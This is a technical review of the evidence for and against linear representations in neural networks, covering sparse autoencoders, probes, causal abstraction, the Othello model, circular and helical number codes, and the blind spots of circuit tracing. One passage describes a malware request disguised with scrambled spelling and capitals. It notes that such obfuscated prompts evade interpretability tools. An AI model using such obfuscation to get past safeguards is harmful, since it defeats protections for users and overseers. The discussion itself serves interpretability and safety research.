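Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of a transformer makes linearity necessary, not just convenient. Much of the information that passes between a transformer's parts goes through plain matrices. An attention head multiplies the activations it draws on by fixed matrices before adding the result to the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Suppose one of these steps reads a feature from an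 activation h as the dot product w · h. Moving h perpendicular to w doesn't change the result, so in every context the reading depends only on the component of h along w.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that features a linear step can read are linear. MLPs and attention weights are nonlinear, so both can use information that no single linear step could extract.

The experiment in the same paper is more informative. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They replaced its unembedding matrix, the usual linear output step, with an MLP. In some runs the MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded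 in exactly those runs. So a network sometimes uses nonlinear representations when its output step can read them, which suggests that the usual linear step pushes networks towards representing features as directions.

That push should be strongest just before the unembedding matrix, and earlier proofs that training favours linear structure also cover only the last layer. Yet Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network, and that most known nonlinear examples come from the last layer. Explaining this mismatch between theory and experiment is an open problem.

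A different argument concerns storage. A network that stored features as directions would have a problem if it soon ran out of room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions d a network needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. They distinguish linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a small error. Leaving out constant factors, their results and older ones give

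nonlinear decoding: d ≈ k × log(m/k) is enough

linear decoding: d ≈ k² × log(m) is enough, and d must be at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

The k² comes from guarding against the worst case. Each active feature interferes slightly with the reading of every other. If k features are active and their interference all has the same sign, the total stays below an error ε only if each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε². Interference is typically much smaller because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, but Garg and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every combination of features, including those where nothing cancels.

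Because the number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even with linear decoding. This removes one reason to doubt the linear hypothesis. But if the number of active features doubles, linear decoding needs about four times as many dimensions, while nonlinear decoding needs about twice as many. A network short of dimensions might therefore store features as directions that only a nonlinear step can read. An SAE could miss some of these, since its encoder reads each feature with a dot product, a constant and a simple nonlinear function, and Garg and colleagues show that the constant and the nonlinear function barely help. The nonlinear decoder in the proof solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which would take far more compute than an SAE's encoder.

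Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one the network uses to write it. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" with (1, 0) would pick up 0.6 from every happy text. Reading it with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A probe that uses this reading direction can therefore be perfectly accurate and still make a poor steering vector.

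*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), by the same three researchers, assumes the hypothesis and derives predictions from it. If activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, larger SAEs should keep the features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. Many researchers had expected features to keep splitting into narrower ones. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

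This is a better test than another example of a linear feature, because the predictions could have failed. However, 30% of the features still have no lasting match. The theory also predicts only what SAEs will find, and an SAE can only describe activations as sums of directions. A curved structure that occurs often might produce equally stable features. Developers also usually train embedding models to give similar texts a high dot product, which may make these models more linear than models that generate text.

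### What a powerful probe can learn by itself

The best practical argument for linear methods is that more flexible ones can find things that aren't there. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this danger in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags contain no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

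| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, so the problem was the probe's capacity more than its nonlinearity. Linear probes can have this problem too, since the linear one reached 71.2% accuracy on the meaningless task.

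Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a probe can predict random labels without learning them entirely on its own, because the network's activations may already encode what the control task needs.

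Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes beat it.

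### Maps that can match any algorithm

Interventions are supposed to solve this problem, but Sutter and colleagues show that they don't if the method is flexible enough.

They study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For the two-name task, one algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The third name is the giver, and the answer is the other name. To find this variable, a researcher learns an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms an activation so that part of it holds the variable. The researcher then replaces that part with the same part from a sentence in the other order, reverses the map, and lets the network finish its run. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now choose the other name. The score is the share of swaps after which the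 network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers use a linear alignment map, which amounts to rotating the activation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
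- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

If an activation still contains the whole input, an unlimited map can recover the input, run any algorithm on it, and return an activation that makes the later layers give the desired answer. The researcher would then attribute to the network a computation that the map did.

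This also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map to score 100% on the two-name task for Pythia models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They also followed a 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The scores of linear maps rose with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

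Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who assume linearity may miss what the network does, but without that assumption they can find any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour the linear hypothesis because linear maps tracked the model's learning, but they could not give a formal reason for it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

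The result is strong evidence that claims about a network's algorithm need some restriction on the map, but weaker evidence that the map should be linear. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names that were not in its training data, its score dropped sharply. A researcher could therefore allow a nonlinear map but require it to work on new names, to fail on a network with random parameters, or to stay below a certain size. None of these checks takes much compute. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the map case by case, and using a linear one where there is reason to believe that the features are linear.

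### The Othello case

The best-known dispute about a nonlinear representation concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The lists gave only the squares played, without the rules or any description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

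To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that these probes predicted a different board, the model's moves changed too. They concluded that the model represented the board, and did so nonlinearly.

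Nanda and colleagues took the same model and asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. The table gives the range of accuracy across the model's layers.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

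A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let t be +1 on odd-numbered moves, when "mine" means black, and −1 on even-numbered ones. If black is +1 and white is −1, a disc's colour is m × t. Suppose a linear probe computes a weighted sum of m and t plus a constant, and its output must be positive for black and negative for white. Black discs have (m, t) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Adding the probe's outputs for these two cases cancels the weights and leaves twice the constant, so the constant must be positive. White discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the same sum shows that the constant must be negative. No linear probe can therefore compute colour from m and t, however clearly the network represents them. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m by t, so the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was probably in the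 probe.

The new labels also worked for interventions. On 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. The model's predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based edits of Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no edit. Nanda and colleagues also used directions to trace part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used, and the vectors they write point almost opposite to the "empty" direction. Late in the game, though, the model often computed its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions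 of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

Supporters of the linear hypothesis can reasonably cite this case. Taking the hypothesis seriously meant treating the failure of linear probes as a sign that the labels might be wrong, which led to a simpler description and better control. But the nonlinear probe was essential because it showed that the information was there, which gave others a reason to look for a better description. With only linear probes, Li and colleagues could easily have concluded that the model barely tracked the board.

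The case also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. If a linear probe fails, defenders of the hypothesis can always suggest that it should have targeted a different feature. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. The network might contain a neuron that holds the squared distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, and Nanda and colleagues concede that the natural choice may be "in the eye of the beholder".

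The labels "mine" and "yours" fit the symmetry of Othello and passed a causal test, so they were more than a convenient relabelling. Othello also has short, known rules that help a researcher guess which features a model might use. A language model comes with no such rules, so when a linear probe fails on one, it is hard to tell whether the researcher chose the wrong labels or the model represents the property in a form that no relabelling turns into a direction.

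## Representations that single directions describe poorly

With new labels, researchers could describe an apparently nonlinear representation in the Othello network as a set of directions. In several other networks, researchers have worked out the form of a representation and found that no single direction describes it. The literature often calls all of these cases nonlinear, but some are much harder for linear methods to handle than others.

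A feature can need several dimensions and still be linear. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). The circle lies in a plane, so two dot products recover a day's position exactly. One is not enough, because the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A method that searches for planes as well as directions would easily find this feature.

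The points between the days may or may not have meaning. If the arc from Monday to Tuesday represented the hours of Monday, the feature would be a curved manifold, a smooth curve or surface on which every point has a meaning. Dot products would still recover the coordinates, but steering in a straight line would fail because, for example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies near the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

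Some codes hold information that no dot product can extract. For example, a network could store the digits 4 and 7 as the single number 4.7. Rounding down gives the 4, and subtracting 4 and multiplying by ten gives the 7. Multiplying by a fixed weight and adding a constant can't extract the second digit, because the result would have to be the same for 4.7 and 5.7 but different for 4.7 and 4.8.

### Circles for days and months

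Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping similar SAE directions. In GPT-2 small, they scored 1,000 groups on whether the activations could be split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The groups for days, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The team calls these features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

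To test whether models use the circles that represent days and months, researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carries nearly everything these models use to identify the starting day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, which shows that a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

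Later work on ordinary numbers suggests that at least one model does not add days by moving around the circle.

### Number helices and calendar arithmetic

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers as helices. A helix combines a line, along which the number grows, with circles that repeat at fixed intervals. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. They call this method of adding angles the "Clock" algorithm. As evidence for it, they report that MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, which MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then read. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a 27-dimensional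 principal component analysis.

A few dot products are enough to recover a position on a helix, but adding two angles takes multiplication. The cosine of a + b is cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which can't be written as a weighted sum of cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b. So linear methods can work for reading a representation even when they can't describe the computation on it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same machinery for months as for addition. Asked what month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from months into addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never gave a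 month.

The layers where the circle appears support this account. The answer emerges at the last token around layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a calendar circle there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they instead found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. In that layer, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

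Feucht and colleagues confirmed by steering that the number circles affect the model's answers. With probes trained only on addition, they could change answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to make the circles ten times their usual size. Engels and colleagues were right that changing the day circle changes the answer, but their test could not show how the model gets from one day to another. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, so Mistral 7B might use a different method.

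### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the day circle was continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as one would expect if the circle represented time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They also ran a causal test on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

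Other results also suggest seven separate states. When the team moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days pulled the activation towards the centre of the ring, not along the arc between the days. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the team subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused for all days alike.

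This favours linear methods because an SAE can give each day its own direction and lose little, although the directions overlap and the list of features would not show that the days form a cycle. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues left colour and other continuous concepts for later work. They also note that low sensitivity to small changes may not be a reliable sign of a separate state.

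### A curve that a linear probe missed

Line length is a better candidate for a true curve. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to detect when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

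Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. The researchers argue that a single direction would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, while 150 perpendicular directions would waste space. A linear probe after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who ran only the probe could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

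Causal tests showed that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it seriously harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the position in the subspace with the average position for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. The curve's shape also helps explain how the model estimates the room left on a line. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, and the match is strongest when the count and width differ by a particular amount. Several heads tuned to different amounts together produce the estimate.

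Ten sparse features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, and the pieces between them approximate it well. The team also found the curve through these features. They had first tried probing and patching without features, but made little progress because they were training probes for quantities the model does not cleanly represent. Still, they say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time and works best for known quantities that vary continuously. Nobody has a list of such quantities for refusal or planning.

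### Codes stored in magnitude

The clearest case of a representation that dot products can't decode comes from recurrent networks, an older and much smaller kind of network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and stores everything it retains in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

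The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, so that replacing the contents of one subspace would change one token. This worked for large networks and failed completely for small ones. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which also worked for medium-sized networks but not for small ones. After noticing that the small networks took in less and less of each new token, they guessed that these networks encoded position as magnitude. Under this scheme, changing a token means subtracting its vector and adding the new token's vector, both scaled to the magnitude for that position. The table gives the share of such edits that produced the intended sequence.

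| Numbers in the memory vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of tokens | Magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations, because reading a token requires first peeling off the ones stored at larger magnitudes, much as you subtract the 4 from 4.7 to get 0.7. The edits are causal interventions, so they show that the small networks use this code. The linear method succeeded on equally small networks of a different design, so its failure here was not just a weakness of the method.

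The networks resorted to magnitude codes only when they were short of dimensions, which fits the theoretical result that nonlinear decoding needs fewer of them. A large language model has thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so the experiment doesn't settle whether such a model is short of dimensions too. Lee and colleagues' table of published counterexamples lists magnitude codes only for recurrent networks. Most of the other entries are circles and spirals, including one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, and such shapes can fit in a few dimensions. This pattern may reflect what models contain, or how researchers find circles, which is by projecting activations onto planes.

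### What SAEs fail to rebuild

Some of the SAE error that more compute would not remove may come from structure that isn't a sum of directions. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what SAE error contains, using existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They took the error vector, x − x̂, and fitted the matrix B that best predicts it from the original activation x. This divides the error in two:

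x − x̂ = Bx + nonlinear error

An SAE that lacks a feature direction v leaves out exactly the part of the activation x along v, and a matrix B can recover that part from x. Missing linear features should therefore appear mostly in Bx, the linear prediction of the SAE's error. This prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

Larger SAEs had less linear error, as expected if they were learning features that smaller SAEs missed. But at a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error in the middle layers of Gemma 2 stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes. If this holds at larger sizes, scaling up the same type of SAE will never remove the nonlinear error. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active features barely reduced it. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one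 trained on the linear error, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

"Nonlinear error" means error that no matrix can predict from x, and an SAE can produce it even when every feature is a direction. Suppose an SAE leaves out a feature whenever its strength is below 1 and rebuilds it perfectly otherwise. The error then grows with the strength up to 1 and drops to zero, which no matrix can reproduce. Engels and colleagues found that the SAE's own output predicted half of the variance in the nonlinear error, so much of it could come from the SAE. They also found that a linear probe on x could predict the squared length of x almost perfectly, as one would expect if activations were sums of many separate directions. The constant error is a good reason to look for other structure, but only weak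 evidence that it exists. All of these SAEs date from 2024. In some layers outside the middle, the nonlinear error did shrink a little as SAEs grew.

### Buying more pieces of the same circle

More compute could also be wasted on the part of the activations that SAEs reconstruct. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Four directions, two for each axis, are enough to reconstruct every point. But the loss kept falling as the SAEs got more directions, because each point then lay closer to one of them.

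A rough calculation shows why. If neighbouring directions are an angle Δ apart (in radians) and the SAE rebuilds each point from the two nearest, the feature strengths add up on average to

(2/Δ) × tan(Δ/2).

The sum is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The sparsity penalty is λ times this sum, so with λ = 0.1, going from eight directions to 24 lowers the loss by about 0.005 whenever the circle is active.

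An SAE with 16 spare directions could instead learn 16 new features. Each would lower the loss from 1 to 0.1 whenever it occurred, a far larger gain per occurrence than refining the circle gives. But if the circle is active on 1% of tokens, refining it lowers the average loss more unless the new features each occur more than about once in 300,000 tokens. An SAE trained to minimise its loss would therefore describe the weekdays in finer detail and miss features rarer than that.

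Michaud and colleagues work out when this becomes severe. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the SAE gives it n directions. A large α means that rare features are very rare, and a small β means that extra directions keep helping for a long time. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of directions N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

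N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many directions finds only five times as many features. One curved feature can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know if real SAEs behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. From how language models scale, they very speculatively estimate an α between 0.07 and 0.34, which would be large enough to cause this behavior. They also infer an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in Gemma Scope, but their own formula gives a negative α for the slopes they report.

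Their strongest argument against the problem is that real features vary in strength, so the points fill a band around the circle instead of a thin line. SAEs trained on such data stopped improving after about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because an SAE feature fires when a dot product passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that makes a feature fire within 15 degrees of its direction at strength 1 makes it fire within 61 degrees at strength 2, and not at all at 0.9. Fine divisions of the circle therefore don't work at every strength. The circles for days of the week that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 do vary in strength.

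Real SAEs seem to lie in between. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs of nearly identical directions in a set of Gemma Scope SAEs, which is evidence against SAEs placing hundreds of features on one small circle. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in all five types of SAE they trained on Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, the SAEs spread each curve over many more features than it has dimensions. Some features for years responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so a researcher who looked at only one of them would not learn that the model represents years on a curve.

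After an SAE had divided a curve among several features, Bhalla and colleagues could often reassemble it by checking which features fire together and which exclude each other. Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, worked less well because features for different parts of a curve may point in very different directions. The new method also found a curve for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround because it depends on how cleanly the SAE has divided the curve.

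### New combinations of familiar concepts

Linear methods can fail even when the strong linear hypothesis is true. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding up concept directions, using more concepts than dimensions. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. Suppose concept 1 always appears with concept 2 during training. A probe for concept 1 can score well by partly detecting concept 2, and then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3 instead.

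Linear probes did much worse on the new combinations, and SAEs had no consistent advantage over them. The activations still contained the information, since an algorithm that knew the true directions and searched for the best sparse combination separately for each activation was about 97% accurate at every scale from 50 to 10,000 concepts. Giving the same algorithm the SAE's directions barely helped, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned rather than its simple encoder. When the algorithm had to learn the directions too, it beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% for up to about 500 concepts, then fell behind as the number grew.

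Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks using Gemma 2 2B. The slower algorithm averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The tasks didn't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations, so the results can't show whether the large failures in the artificial data also happen in language models.

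The slower algorithm also takes more compute to use. Each step of its search takes about as many FLOPs as one run of an SAE of the same size. With the 16,384 directions used for Gemma 2 2B, a search of 100 steps would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, roughly three times as much as running the model. That is practical for a few thousand texts, but monitoring every token this way would take several times more compute than generating it.

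## What circuit tracing leaves out to stay affordable

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, aims to show how a network gets from one feature to the next. For a single prompt, it produces an attribution graph. The nodes are mostly features, and the edges are the effects of features on one another and on the next token. A complete account of these effects would be too large to compute or read, so Ameisen and colleagues simplify the model in several steps. They also give examples of prompts where the simplifications fail, so others can check what each step leaves out.

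*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model works out the state first, which the correct answer alone could not have shown.

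### Replacing the MLPs

Circuit tracing starts by training a CLT to stand in for the MLP layers, which took an estimated 1% to 2% of training compute in the Gemma 2 examples above. Researchers can often label the CLT's features, and few are active at once. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's 30-million-feature CLT had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

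These errors compound from layer to layer. When the CLT replaced all of its MLPs, the 18-layer model kept the same top prediction on only half of the test prompts. The test was hard because the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because these constants are chosen to make it match. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a researcher who traces an effect back to one cannot trace it any further.

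In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. As with SAE error, the error could come from missing features or from structure that no sum of features captures. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use similarly unusual text, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

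Two scores measure how much of the model's computation is left unexplained in error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt. On an example prompt, a graph from a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

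The large gap in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, though these lengths were measured on a different prompt. If errors contribute 20% of the influence at each step, the share left after 2.3 steps is 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. If they contribute 22% at each of 3.7 steps, it is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores. The CLT's main advantage is therefore shorter explanations, which is an advantage only if the model's own computation is that short.

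### Freezing attention

The CLT removes the nonlinear functions in the MLPs, but two other nonlinear operations remain. Attention weights depend on the activations, and so do the numbers that normalisation divides by. Ameisen and colleagues run the model once on the prompt, record both, and treat them as constants. The input to any feature t, before its own threshold, is then a plain sum over earlier nodes:

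input to t = Σ_s a_s × w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of node s, and w_(s→t) is a weight that stays fixed for this prompt. One backward pass from each target node gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on it (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate effects in the real model, while circuit tracing calculates effects exactly in a simplified one.

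Suppose a feature has strength 2 and reaches a later feature through one attention head. The head's attention weight is 0.6, and the later feature picks up half of what arrives, so the edge is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose the attention weight would be 0.1 without a third feature. Removing that third feature would cut the effect from 0.6 to 0.1, but the graph does not attribute any of that difference to it.

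The graph can't explain why the model attended where it did. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and its graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". They chose case studies where attention was not central, so the mechanisms they published are probably not typical of what the model does.

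### Pruning the graph

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On a prompt about an acronym, this setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87 but gave the researchers about four times as many nodes to interpret. They also group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

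The graph leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, although their inactivity can be the explanation. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invents an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the CLT has tens of millions of inactive features to search. The team found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work when a researcher already suspects what is missing, but they give up much of circuit tracing's advantage, which is that it needs no hypothesis in advance.

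### One prompt at a time

A graph describes one prompt, and its features may not carry over to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT got larger. They could also calculate feature-to-feature weights that hold for every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that never activate together. Filtering these out requires data on which features activate together, and the filter would also remove connections where one feature always prevents another from activating.

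Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, including the intermediate Texas step in Gemma 2 2B. In their joint account on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

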